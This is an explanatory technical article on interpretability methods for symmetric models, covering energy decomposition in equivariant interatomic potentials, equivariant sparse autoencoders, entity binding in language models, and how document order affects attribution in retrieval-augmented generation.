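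The true expansion is also hard to read. Suppose every cluster of m atoms has a binding energy of mε. A pair then contributes 2ε, a triple 3ε − 3 × 2ε = −3ε, and a group of four 4ε. In a cluster of eight, the 28 pairs add up to 56ε, so an explanation that stopped at pairs would give seven times the true binding energy of 8ε. The 56 triples add up to −168ε. The quantum calculations for hydrogen show the same alternating signs, with terms that grow with the number of atoms.

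Adding fragments to the training data corrects the terms. With 1% of the 98,400 available fragments, MACE and PET came close to the reference for groups of up to six atoms. With all the fragments, MACE's errors on intact clusters rose by a factor of 3.4, while PET's fell below their original level.

### Relevance through equivariant layers

Relevance propagation needs no fragments, because it divides up the output for the intact molecule. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) judged that gradient and perturbation methods could not fully explain the importance of geometric features, and called for methods designed for equivariant networks. In response, *On Explaining Equivariant Graph Networks via Improved Relevance Propagation* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EquiGX, which extends relevance propagation to networks whose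 features have degrees, like those described above. Its rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates each layer by a first-order Taylor expansion around a chosen reference point and treats the terms as the inputs' shares of the relevance.

Where the network adds up atomic energies or messages from neighbours, the backward pass can give each term its own share of the relevance. Where the network mixes vectors linearly, the backward pass can divide the relevance in proportion to their contributions. The difficult steps are gating and the tensor product, because both multiply two inputs.

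If a message is the product of a neighbour's feature, 2, and a number that depends on the neighbour's position, 3, the relevance to divide is 6. An expansion around the point where the feature is 0 and the position number is 3 gives all 6 to the feature. An expansion around the point where the feature is 2 and the position number is 0 gives all 6 to the position. An expansion around the point where both are 0 gives no relevance to either, because the product has zero slope there. Giving 3 to each also preserves the total. In EquiGX, or any other method that separates geometry from atom type, the share of a prediction attributed to each is therefore partly a convention.

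With vector features, relevance scores can change when the input is rotated, a difficulty that ordinary relevance propagation does not have. Suppose an atom adds two messages, (2, 0) and (−1, 1), and the output is the squared length of their sum, (1, 1), which is 2. Some common propagation rules pass relevance only to inputs with the same sign as the result. Applied to each component separately, such a rule gives the x-component's relevance of 1 to the first message and the y-component's relevance of 1 to the second, so the two messages get equal scores. If the vectors are rotated by 45 degrees so that the sum lies along the x-axis, the first message supplies the whole x-component and the y-component of the sum is 0. The scores become 2 and 0, even though the prediction has not changed.

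Dividing the relevance by dot products avoids this. The dot product of each message with the sum is 2 for the first message and 0 for the second, whichever way the axes point. So a propagation rule can respect rotation, but it doesn't do so just because the network does. Xu and colleagues note that Ling and colleagues did not establish that EquiGX's explanations are equivariant. Users can test this by rotating a molecule and checking whether its atoms' scores stay the same.

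Ling and colleagues tested EquiGX on synthetic and real datasets, and it identified critical geometric structures and outperformed the alternative methods. These results suggest that its rules are useful, but a method can identify the right structure in one orientation and still assign different scores in another.

### Water, methane and a small protein

Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Peering inside the black box*, applied relevance propagation to potentials that merge several atoms into one bead so that large systems take less computation to simulate. They trained two equivariant networks, PaiNN and SO3Net, on methane and on water, with one bead per molecule. PaiNN uses features up to degree 1 and SO3Net up to degree 2.

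GNN-LRP produces the explanations by scoring the walks along which information passes through the layers. The researchers added up the scores of all walks that visit the same two beads to get a two-body contribution, and did the same for triples. Because the output is an energy, a negative score means the interaction stabilises the system.

In both fluids, the two-body score rose steeply when two beads came very close, as expected for molecules that cannot overlap. The network's design forces the score to zero at the largest distance at which it connects two beads, so the informative scores are those at distances in between. For water, both networks gave a clearly negative score at about 3 Å, the distance between neighbouring molecules in the liquid. For methane, PaiNN had only a slight dip and SO3Net had none.

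Three-body scores were close to zero for methane. For water, walks that kept moving from bead to bead were stabilising, especially at angles of 50 to 60 degrees, while walks that stayed at one bead for a step were mostly destabilising. Bonneau and colleagues think these destabilising walks correct for two-body attractions that are too strong.

An independent check supports the contrast between the fluids. A model with only two-body interactions reproduced the structure of methane but not the angles between water molecules, so the scores correctly identified water as the fluid that needs interactions beyond pairs. The check is better evidence than agreement with physical intuition because it does not use relevance propagation.

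The individual numbers are less reliable because scores for single configurations varied widely around the averages. The networks also learned from forces, which determine an energy only up to a constant, so the sign of a score near zero may mean little.

The third system was NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids, modelled with one bead per amino acid. In the folded state, the strongest stabilising pairs lay mainly in the known helix and sheets. One exception was a destabilising pair of a charged glutamate and a water-repelling valine, which is chemically plausible. NTL9 can fold along two routes. The scores showed which sheet was still unstable in each route's intermediate state, which agreed with earlier simulations.

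Bonneau and colleagues then changed the identity of single beads to imitate mutations. Replacing the water-repelling isoleucine at position 4 with the polar asparagine destabilised its contacts with neighbouring sheets. Replacing the leucine at position 30 with the larger phenylalanine destabilised the whole helix and also affected pairs that did not include the mutated bead. This was a small test, with only two mutations, both at positions chosen because laboratory experiments had already shown that they matter for stability.

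The relevance propagation study concluded that PaiNN and SO3Net learned essentially the same interactions, while Chong and colleagues found that MACE, SOAP-BPNN and PET learned different ones. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Relevance propagation divides the energy of an intact system, for which both networks are accurate, while the many-body expansion requires the energies of fragments. PaiNN and SO3Net are also much more alike than the other three networks are.

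The number of walks multiplies with every layer, which limits this approach. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) computes the total for a chosen group of nodes in a single backward pass, so the computation grows linearly with the number of layers instead of exponentially.

### A model's own division of the energy

Some potentials compute terms that look like an explanation of their output. Allegro, another equivariant network, computes the total energy as a sum of energies for pairs of nearby atoms. Each pair energy is a scalar, so it satisfies every symmetry requirement exactly. An earlier study found that these values can behave like the energies needed to break bonds.

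Shimamura and Nomura (2026), in *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms*, compared the internal energies with a reference from quantum chemistry. The reference method, Interacting Quantum Atoms (IQA), divides a molecule's energy into a term for each atom and a term for each pair. They added atomic energies to Allegro and trained one version only on total energies and forces. Another version also learned the atomic IQA terms, but neither version received the pair terms. For part of one molecule, the energies in eV were:

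| Atom or pair | IQA reference | Trained on energies and forces only | Trained on atomic terms as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon | 5.7 | −4.9 | 5.6 |
| Second carbon | 16.9 | −5.0 | 16.3 |
| Oxygen | 5.8 | −3.3 | 5.9 |
| First C–N pair | −13.8 | −0.5 | −12.6 |
| Second C–N pair | −19.4 | −0.6 | −17.2 |

The version in the middle column predicted total energies and forces about as well as ordinary Allegro, but its atomic energies were off by an average of 12.3 eV on the test molecules. Training on the atomic terms reduced this error to 0.2 eV and barely changed the accuracy of the forces. The pair energies then had a correlation of 0.93 with the reference values, even though the network had not been trained on them. They were still off by 2.1 eV on average, and some destabilising pairs had the wrong sign.

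The first version failed because training on total energies alone cannot determine how to divide the energy between atoms and pairs. Moving energy from an atom to its pairs leaves the total unchanged. Shimamura and Nomura acknowledge that IQA is one of several conventions. A chemist who wants an energy for each bond has to choose a convention and train the model on it.

### Whether equivariant models are easier to interpret

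Without equivariance, a network may respond differently to the same molecule in different orientations, and an explanation has to account for these differences. Equivariance removes this obstacle. In an equivariant network, the degree of a feature also determines how it behaves under rotation. Scalars can be studied with ordinary tools. For example, *Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates for Material Generation* (2026) trained a simple network to reconstruct properties of materials from MACE's scalar features. The network recovered chemical composition most easily, but the features also contained information about geometry.

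The scalars matter a great deal for the energy. Bi, Elena and Pinilla (2026), in *Scalar-pathway fidelity improves physical accuracy in short-range equivariant interatomic potentials*, made MACE more accurate by modifying only its scalar part, and saw gains in two other equivariant networks. But a scalar late in the network may be the squared length of a vector, as in the water example, so reading the scalars alone does not show how the geometry contributed to them.

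Symmetry also doesn't determine the choice of features within each degree. If an atom has 64 vector features, they form a table x with three rows and 64 columns. A rotation multiplies the table from the left by D, and mixing the features multiplies it from the right by some matrix M. Since D(xM) = (Dx)M, any mixture of the 64 vectors also rotates correctly. Symmetry therefore doesn't imply that a single column represents something a chemist would recognise.

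In practice, equivariant potentials have not become more readable. *Latent space design of interatomic potentials* (2026) argues that equivariance and the growth to millions or billions of parameters have moved these models further from the physically motivated designs of earlier potentials. The hydrogen experiments do not favour exact symmetry either. MACE's many-body expansion was the tidiest of the three networks, but it was as far from the quantum reference as PET's. PET learned the correct terms without losing accuracy on intact clusters. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of equivariance because the networks differ in many other ways. Isolating it would take two equally accurate networks that differ only in whether the symmetry is built in.

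## Sparse autoencoders on images that can be rotated

The methods described so far score the parts of an input. Researchers also look for features inside a model, such as a direction in its activations that represents the presence of a curve. Single neurons often don't match single concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. This is called superposition, and sparse autoencoders are designed to undo it.

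Let a be the list of activations at one layer. In the standard form, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W_e a + b_e) and â = W_d z + b_d,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Each entry of z is the strength of one candidate feature, and there are usually many more features than activations. The columns of W_d are the directions of the features and together form the dictionary. The list â is a reconstruction of a. Training minimises

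‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to 0. Some versions drop the second term and instead keep only the k largest strengths. According to *Position* (2025), early sparse autoencoders trained directly on images learned interpretable features such as edges.

Nothing in this loss refers to meaning, and different dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well. Rotations make the problem worse. Suppose a layer with two activations represents an upright cup as (1, 0), and each quarter turn of the picture turns this arrow by 90 degrees. If only one feature may be active at a time, the dictionary needs four directions for a single meaning. In general, a group G can require up to |G| directions for each meaning. If the dictionary has room for only three, it can still reconstruct all four activations perfectly with directions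 120 degrees apart:

| Cup | Activations | Feature at 0° | Feature at 120° | Feature at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter turn | (0, 1) | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Half turn | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-quarter turn | (0, −1) | 0.58 | 0 | 1.15 |

No feature in this dictionary is active for all four cups, and two of the three directions match no orientation of the cup.

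### Rotated copies of the same detector

Image networks can contain families of directions that represent the same feature in different orientations. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found ten neurons that detect curves, each in a different orientation, in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on photographs. As a curve rotates, the activation passes from one neuron to the next, so rotating the image approximately shifts the list of ten activations. These neurons are therefore roughly equivariant to rotation, although nobody designed them to be.

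Line detectors repeat after 180 degrees because a half turn leaves a line unchanged, so the orbit of a line has half as many members as the orbit of a curve. Detectors of hatched textures repeat after 90 degrees. Other families vary in size, colour or left-right direction, and some are missing members.

Later layers can turn equivariant features into invariant ones. For example, detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads both feed a unit that responds to dog heads facing either way, and the two sets of weights are mirror images. Olah and colleagues also trained a network with half of its neurons forced to have 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, but it contained counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur.

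### Group crosscoders

Finding these families by hand is slow, and looking at single neurons misses features in superposition. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the search with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. The encoder takes the activations for an image in its original orientation, and the decoder predicts the activations for all 32 versions of that image (16 rotations, each with and without a flip). Each dictionary vector therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version. The sparsity penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its dictionary vector. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors.

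Comparing a feature's blocks shows its symmetry. For a line, the block for the original image resembles the block for the half turn, while for a curve the blocks match only after a full turn.

Photographs contain curves at every angle, so the dictionary can still hold a separate feature for each orientation. The vectors of two such features contain similar blocks in a different order. Gorton therefore measures the similarity of features i and j as the highest cosine similarity over all the rearrangements that G allows:

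S_ij = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ).

A two-dimensional map based on this measure, S_ij, showed clusters that largely matched the known families in one layer of InceptionV1. The map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder had less distinct clusters, but it used plain cosine similarity. S_ij brings rotated copies together by construction, so the clearer clusters may be partly due to the measure.

### One direction and a matrix

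A group crosscoder's decoder grows in proportion to |G|. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by separating what is in the image from how the image is turned. The usual assumption behind sparse autoencoders, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the activations ψ(x) for an input x are a sum of a few feature directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ(x). They extend it to symmetries:

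ψ(gx) = ρ(g)ψ(x) = Σ zᵢ(x) ρ(g)dᵢ.

Here ρ(g) is a matrix that depends on the symmetry g but not on the image. Rotating the input changes the directions but not the strengths. In the cup example, one direction, (1, 0), and the matrix for a quarter turn are enough to describe all four cups, each with strength 1.

The method has two parts, trained independently. The first is an autoencoder that should produce the same strengths and the same reconstruction for every orientation. Let x be the reference version of an image, usually the one in the dataset, and let Enc and Dec be the encoder and decoder. The paper tries three losses:

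1. The canonical loss, ‖ψ(x) − Dec(Enc(ψ(gx)))‖², rewards reconstructing the reference activations from those of a rotated image.
2. The latent loss adds λ‖Enc(ψ(x)) − Enc(ψ(gx))‖² to the usual reconstruction loss for x, so that both versions have similar strengths.
3. The output loss adds λ‖Dec(Enc(ψ(x))) − Dec(Enc(ψ(gx)))‖² instead, so that both versions have similar reconstructions.

With the latent loss, rotated images affect only the encoder. With the other two, they also change the dictionary.

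The second part is a matrix M for one step of the rotation, found by minimising

‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖²

over images and numbers of steps p. Training starts with M equal to the identity matrix, which would be correct if the activations were already invariant. Flips require a second matrix, R. To reconstruct the activations of a rotated image, the autoencoder first produces the reference version, and Mᵖ then rotates it. This last step requires knowing p. That is easy when the researchers rotated the image themselves, but a new photograph doesn't come with this number.

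### A test with known features

Erdogan and Lucic first generated 16-dimensional artificial activations from 8, 16, 18 or 32 known features. A matrix moved each feature through an orbit of four directions. Even eight features therefore have 32 directions in total, twice the number of dimensions, which makes the problem much harder for an ordinary autoencoder than if each feature had only one direction.

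The equivariant versions reconstructed the activations less accurately than the ordinary ones. But as the number of features grew, they were better at recovering the true directions and at detecting which features were active. The artificial data follow the extended hypothesis exactly, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption holds.

Another run of the test used a randomly chosen reference member in each orbit. With 32 features, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was still 0.77 to 0.81. Detecting a feature from the single best entry of z was much less reliable, with an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) between 0.29 and 0.45.

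### Shapes, galaxies and blood cells

The hypothesis is less certain for trained networks, because the effect of a rotation on a nonlinear network's activations may not be captured by a single matrix. The next experiments used artificial pictures with one shape in each quadrant, photographs of galaxies and images of blood cells. The table shows how much of the variance in the rotated images' activations is explained by M, and how much by the original activations unchanged. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the variance unexplained by the original activations is explained by M.

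| Data and network | Unchanged activations | Learned matrix | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, small convolutional network | 17.6% | 99.3% | 99% |
| Shapes, small fully connected network | 66.8% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Shapes, vision transformer | 95.0% | 98.1% | 62% |
| Galaxies, convolutional network | 90.8% | 94.2% | 37% |
| Blood cells, vision transformer | 77.7% | 88.3% | 48% |

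These figures are for quarter turns. On the shapes, M explained more than 97% of the variance for every network, with or without flips. On the real images, M explained less, and much of that variance could be explained without a matrix because the networks were already nearly invariant. M accounted for less than half of what rotation changed in those networks.

The authors compared the features by training probes, simple classifiers that predict a known property of the image from the autoencoder's output. For the shapes, they used 180 yes-or-no questions of four types. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three networks when eight features could be active and each probe used reconstructions from 16 selected features. "Ordinary" is the best of four autoencoders that ignore symmetry, and "equivariant" is the best of the three losses.

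| Question about a shape | Ordinary, turns | Equivariant, turns | Ordinary, turns and flips | Equivariant, turns and flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it present? | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| In this orientation? | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| In this position? | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| In this position and orientation? | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

An equivariant version scored best in 79 of the 80 comparisons in the paper's tables. The exception is the question about position with turns and flips in the table above.

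The largest gains were on questions about orientation, where the comparison may favour the new method. Its reconstructions pass through M and R before reaching the probe, a step that uses the true rotation and flip, whereas an ordinary autoencoder has to encode that information in its features. The gains in the table are at most 0.04 on the question of whether a shape is present, which doesn't depend on rotation.

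The galaxy and blood cell probes avoided this problem because they used only the feature strengths. They sorted galaxies into four classes and blood cells into 18 types, and the probes trained on equivariant features were again the most accurate. On galaxies, their accuracy matched that of probes trained on the network's own activations. The canonical and output losses worked best for galaxies and the latent loss worked best for cells, so a user may need labelled data to choose a loss.

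### Worse reconstructions, more useful features

Ordinary autoencoders mostly had lower reconstruction errors than equivariant ones on the galaxies, the blood cells and the vision transformer for shapes. The reverse was true for the two small networks trained on shapes. Of the three losses used on galaxies, the latent loss gave the best reconstructions and the least accurate probes.

Erdogan and Lucic suggest that ordinary autoencoders learn directions that don't match any true feature but help reconstruct many unrelated inputs. In the cup example, three such directions reconstruct every cup perfectly, but a probe that can read only one of them will miss the cup in at least one orientation. The equivariant autoencoder must use the same strengths for every orientation, so it loses any detail that changes with rotation in a way M can't reproduce. This raises its error, but the lost detail may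 be irrelevant to the probe's task.

The results for the galaxies and blood cells may also have a simpler explanation. Their labels don't depend on rotation, so removing the effects of rotation should help a probe whether or not the individual features are more meaningful. Averaging an ordinary autoencoder's feature strengths over the four orientations would also remove these effects, and comparing the new features with this average would show how much they add. The paper's five baselines don't include it.

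Probing also can't show that the network uses a feature. The encoder has two layers of its own and is trained to give an object the same feature strengths whether it is upright or inverted, even if the network later treats the two orientations differently. The autoencoder may therefore have created the invariance itself, whereas concept classifiers applied to an invariant layer rely on invariance the network already has. Testing whether the network uses a feature would require changing the feature's strength inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected.

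### Reorderings of four or more elements

The method covers groups in which every symmetry has the form gᵖhᑫ, meaning one transformation applied p times and another applied q times. Examples include quarter turns with flips, and the six reorderings of three elements, which combine a cycle through all three with a swap of two.

Four elements have 24 reorderings. Repeating any one of them restores the starting order within four repetitions, so p and q can each have at most four useful values. That gives at most 16 combinations, too few to produce all 24 reorderings. With five elements, there are at most 36 combinations for 120 reorderings, and the gap keeps growing as elements are added.

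Erdogan and Lucic note that more matrices would extend the approach, though they used at most two. For n elements, n − 1 matrices are enough in principle: one that cycles the first two elements, one that cycles the first three, and so on. A cycle of k elements returns to its start after k steps, so the matrices give 2 × 3 × … × n combinations, which is the number of possible orders. Ten elements would need nine matrices and have 3,628,800 orders, so training could use only a sample of them. Small errors in the matrices would also accumulate when they are multiplied.

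Networks designed for sets don't need such matrices. A Deep Sets network applies φ to each element separately, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder applied to φ(x) finds the same features whatever the element's position in the input. The difficulty arises when a model processes a set's elements in order, as language models do.

### How language models bind items in a list

Suppose one sentence of a prompt places Alice in the French capital, and the next places Bob in the Thai capital. Swapping the two sentences doesn't change any facts, but a model has to keep track of which country belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark the members of a pair with a shared label, which they call a binding ID. The activations for person e and country a in pair k are approximately

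f_E(e) + b_E(k) and f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The first term represents the word, and the second represents the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches his.

They tested this on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model by adding and subtracting the difference between the two labels. Swapping the countries' labels reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now paired each person with the wrong country. Swapping the people's labels had the same effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

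Addition keeps the number of directions small. If 50 countries can each appear in any of three pairs, a dictionary needs only 53 directions, instead of one for each of the 150 combinations. Reordering the pairs also has a simpler effect than rotating an image. It adds the same vector to every country that moves from the first pair to the second, rather than multiplying the activations by a matrix like M.

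Labels from one task also worked in another. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in lists of three pairs with labels from a task about fruit, accuracy was 80%, compared with 88% for labels from the original task and about 31% for random vectors. However, one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

Binding IDs depend less on the exact location of a word than on the order in which the pairs appear. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied longer texts in which each person has several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. They found a grid in the activations of two models with about eight billion parameters. One axis is the order in which the text introduces the people, and the other is the order in which it introduces the relations. Moving an attribute's activations within the grid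 changed the models' answers. The grid kept its overall structure when the researchers shuffled the attributes of everyone except the first person.

If Bob comes first in one prompt and second in another, his label changes, so a feature for "second pair" refers to different people in different prompts. Averaging that feature over prompts would be as uninformative as averaging the scores of "element 3" over many sets. The same problem can arise with longer items such as documents, whose hidden states can cluster by their order in the prompt.

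In longer lists, models use other cues besides order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) separated three cues by copying activations between prompts. The first prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the first. If these activations carry the position "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If they carry the name Ann, it should answer "ale", and if they carry a pointer to the word "pie", it should answer "pie".

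All three answers occurred. With 20 groups of items, one small model relied on position at the start and end of the list, but position alone explained only about 20% of its answers in the middle. The position signal there spread to neighbouring groups, and the name and the pointer, which don't depend on order, had more influence. A formula combining all three cues predicted the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone. This suggests that a symmetry-based account of lists would need both features that change with the order and features that don't.

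Binding IDs also depend on the training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on lists of two pairs. Changing the label switched the answer to the other pair's attribute 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five words and close to 100% of the time with larger ones. The rate also reached 100% in a network without attention, so binding IDs don't require a transformer.

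Experiments on binding also show that a probe can sometimes read information in a model's activations that did not determine the model's output. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models eight pairs and looked at the questions they answered wrongly. On average over 14 open models, a probe still found the correct answer in the activations 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight.

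They then intervened in eight models, using lists of six pairs. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the activations towards the probe's answer, which raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. The effect varied greatly. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even pushing the activations towards the correct answer fixed only 18% of the errors.

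## Separating a document's content from its position in a prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches documents related to a question, and a language model writes an answer based on them. The order of these documents often shouldn't matter. Someone who asks about the side effects of a medicine should get the same answer whichever leaflet comes first. But the software has to put the leaflets into the prompt in some order, and the model processes them as a sequence. If reordering them changes the answer, a document's score in an explanation of that answer depends on its position as well as its content.

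### How order enters the model

Attention, the central operation in a language model, updates each token with a weighted average over other tokens. The weights depend on the tokens' contents, and an average ignores order, so attention alone would treat the prompt as a set. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) describes two components that break this symmetry.

Position encoding gives each token a number for its place in the prompt. Absolute encodings use the number itself, and relative encodings use the distance between two tokens. Moving a document to the front of the list changes its position and its distance from the question, so both types depend on the order of the documents.

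The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If document A comes before document B, tokens in B can attend to A, but tokens in A can't attend to B. This reveals the order even without position encoding. Suppose each layer replaces each token's number with the mean of the numbers that token can attend to. After one layer, (4, 7, 7) becomes (4, 5.5, 6), and (7, 4, 7) becomes (7, 5.5, 6). The last token holds 6 in both cases because it averages the same three numbers. After a second layer, it holds 5.17 in the first case and 6.17 in the second.

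### How much the order matters

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested models with 20 documents per question. Only one document contained the answer, and it appeared in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions when it answered without extended reasoning.

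| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

These gaps are small compared with the drop of more than 20 points that earlier researchers found in GPT-3.5 when the relevant document was in the middle. Most models still did best with the document at the beginning or end. The accuracy of two DeepSeek models varied less with position when they reasoned at length before answering. Some of the smallest gaps may be noise, since two points is about ten questions out of 500, and random variation would usually produce some gap between the best and worst results even if position had no effect.

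However, a stable average can hide many changed answers. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in each of two orders, as many as 60 answers could switch between right and wrong. The other 19 documents were also selected at random, so they were probably easier to ignore than documents a search system had chosen for their similarity to the question.

In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) studied individual questions by running two eight-billion-parameter models on all 120 orders of five retrieved documents, which together had fewer than 1,000 tokens. In a separate test on 1,000 questions, they fixed the position of the document with the answer and reordered the others. For LLaMA-3-8B, reordering produced wrong answers at a rate of 50.8% when the relevant document was first, 71.4% when it was second, and between 81.9% and 85.5% when it was in one of the last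 three places.

The rate may include questions that the model would get wrong in any order, so the increase between positions is more informative than the rate at any one position. The rate also gives more weight to rare failures than average accuracy does. Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling the original order lowered an ordinarily fine-tuned model's average accuracy by only 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

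Worked examples in a prompt are also often meant as an unordered set. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the order of two to six examples that most harmed LLaMA-3-8B's output. The worst order reduced the quality score to half its average or less for over 50% of inputs on one task and over 80% on another. Adding examples generally improved average performance but could make the worst case worse.

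### One score for two effects

An ordinary Shapley value compares the model's outputs when different groups of documents are present but keeps the documents' order fixed. Suppose a model's confidence in an answer is the sum of the documents' strengths, each multiplied by a weight for its position. The weights are 1 for first place, 0.4 for second and 0.7 for third, and a missing document leaves its place empty. Each document's Shapley value is then its strength multiplied by the weight for its position.

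| Document | Strength | Score in the order A, B, C | Score in the order B, A, C | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| B | 6 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| C | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the order A, B, C, the weakest document has the highest score and the strongest has the lowest. These scores are correct for that prompt, but a reader who used them to rank the documents by strength of evidence would get the order backwards.

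A document's leave-one-out score also depends on how the software removes the document. If it deletes the text of A and closes the gap, B moves into first place and C into second. The total falls from 9.9 to 8, so A's score is 1.9 instead of 4. The score now includes B's gain from moving forward and C's loss from moving into the middle.

### Scores by item and position

Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, separate the two effects by giving each item a score for every position it could occupy. For n items, let φᵢ(σ) be the Shapley value of item i when the items stand in the order σ. The score of item i at position ℓ is

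γ(i, ℓ) = [1 / (n − 1)!] Σ φᵢ(σ),

where the sum runs over the (n − 1)! orders that put item i at position ℓ. Masked items keep their places, so removing one doesn't move the others. The result is a table with a row for each item and a column for each position.

Two numbers summarise each row. Value importance is the mean of the row. Position importance is the slope of the row's best-fit line, so a positive slope means that the item raises the output more when it comes later.

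The paper illustrates this with a game in which a player draws objects from a pile. A hat is worth 3 if the player has already drawn a bag, and nothing otherwise. A pair of gloves is worth 2 under the same condition. In the example, the player draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. The total is 0, because the player draws the hats before the bag and two right-hand gloves don't make a pair. Every ordinary Shapley value is therefore 0.

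Now suppose the objects could come in any order. A hat drawn after the bag adds 3, but only if both are present, so each gets 1.5. A hat at position ℓ comes after the bag in (ℓ − 1)/5 of the orders, so its score is 0.3(ℓ − 1). A bag at position ℓ has on average 3(6 − ℓ)/5 hats after it, so its score is 0.9(6 − ℓ).

| Item | Position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Value importance | Position importance |
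|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hats and the bag matter, but this particular order hides their contribution. (The paper's text describes the hat's slope as strongly negative, which contradicts the rules of its own game. The negative slope belongs to the bag.)

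For an order-blind model, the position part is zero. If reordering the items never changes the output, whichever items are masked, then φᵢ(σ) is the same for every order σ. Each entry in row i averages these equal values, so the row is constant and its slope is 0. Value importance then equals the ordinary Shapley value, which needs to be computed for only one order.

A document can have a slope of 0 even when its score depends on its position. If it scores 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 at the five positions, the best-fitting line is flat, although the document contributes nothing in the middle. Li and colleagues found this U-shape in the accuracy of most models, so anyone applying OrdShap to retrieved documents should look at the full rows as well as the slopes.

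Hill and colleagues tested the method on hospital records and film reviews. The hospital models read a sequence of tests and medications and predicted whether a patient would die or stay for at least three days. Moving items in the direction of their slopes generally raised the probability of the predicted class. Moving the sentences in the film reviews made little difference, which suggests that the review model was nearly insensitive to their order.

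In one patient's record, a standard Shapley method gave a bedside glucose test a high score. OrdShap attributed most of that score to the test's position late in the record. Order is informative in hospital records, since a late test may mean that the patient is still unwell. Retrieved documents have no such timeline, so a large slope more often means that the model has an unwanted sensitivity to position.

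The researchers tested the value-importance scores by keeping or masking the highest-ranked items, shuffling the sequence and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. OrdShap came first in nine of ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. Shuffling favours a method that averages over orders, so this result confirms that the scores measure what they are defined to measure but doesn't show that they explain the original sequence better.

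An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the documents in every order, which takes 32 × 120 = 3,840 runs for five documents and about 3.7 billion for ten. In practice, OrdShap therefore samples subsets and orders, or estimates the two summaries directly by regression.

### What the average explains

Value importance is the equivariant average described in the section on tests with known symmetries, so each document keeps its score when the documents are reordered, even if the model is sensitive to their order. But Crabbé and van der Schaar recommended averaging only when the model is invariant, and a language model usually isn't invariant to document order.

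In the hat game, the value importances add up to 3 × 0.75 + 2.25 = 4.5, which is the average worth of the six objects over all orders. The sequence the player drew was worth 0. Hill and colleagues prove that, in general, value importance is the Shapley value of a game whose payoffs are averages over orders. The scores therefore describe the model's average behavior when the items are shuffled, which may differ from its behavior in the run that produced the answer.

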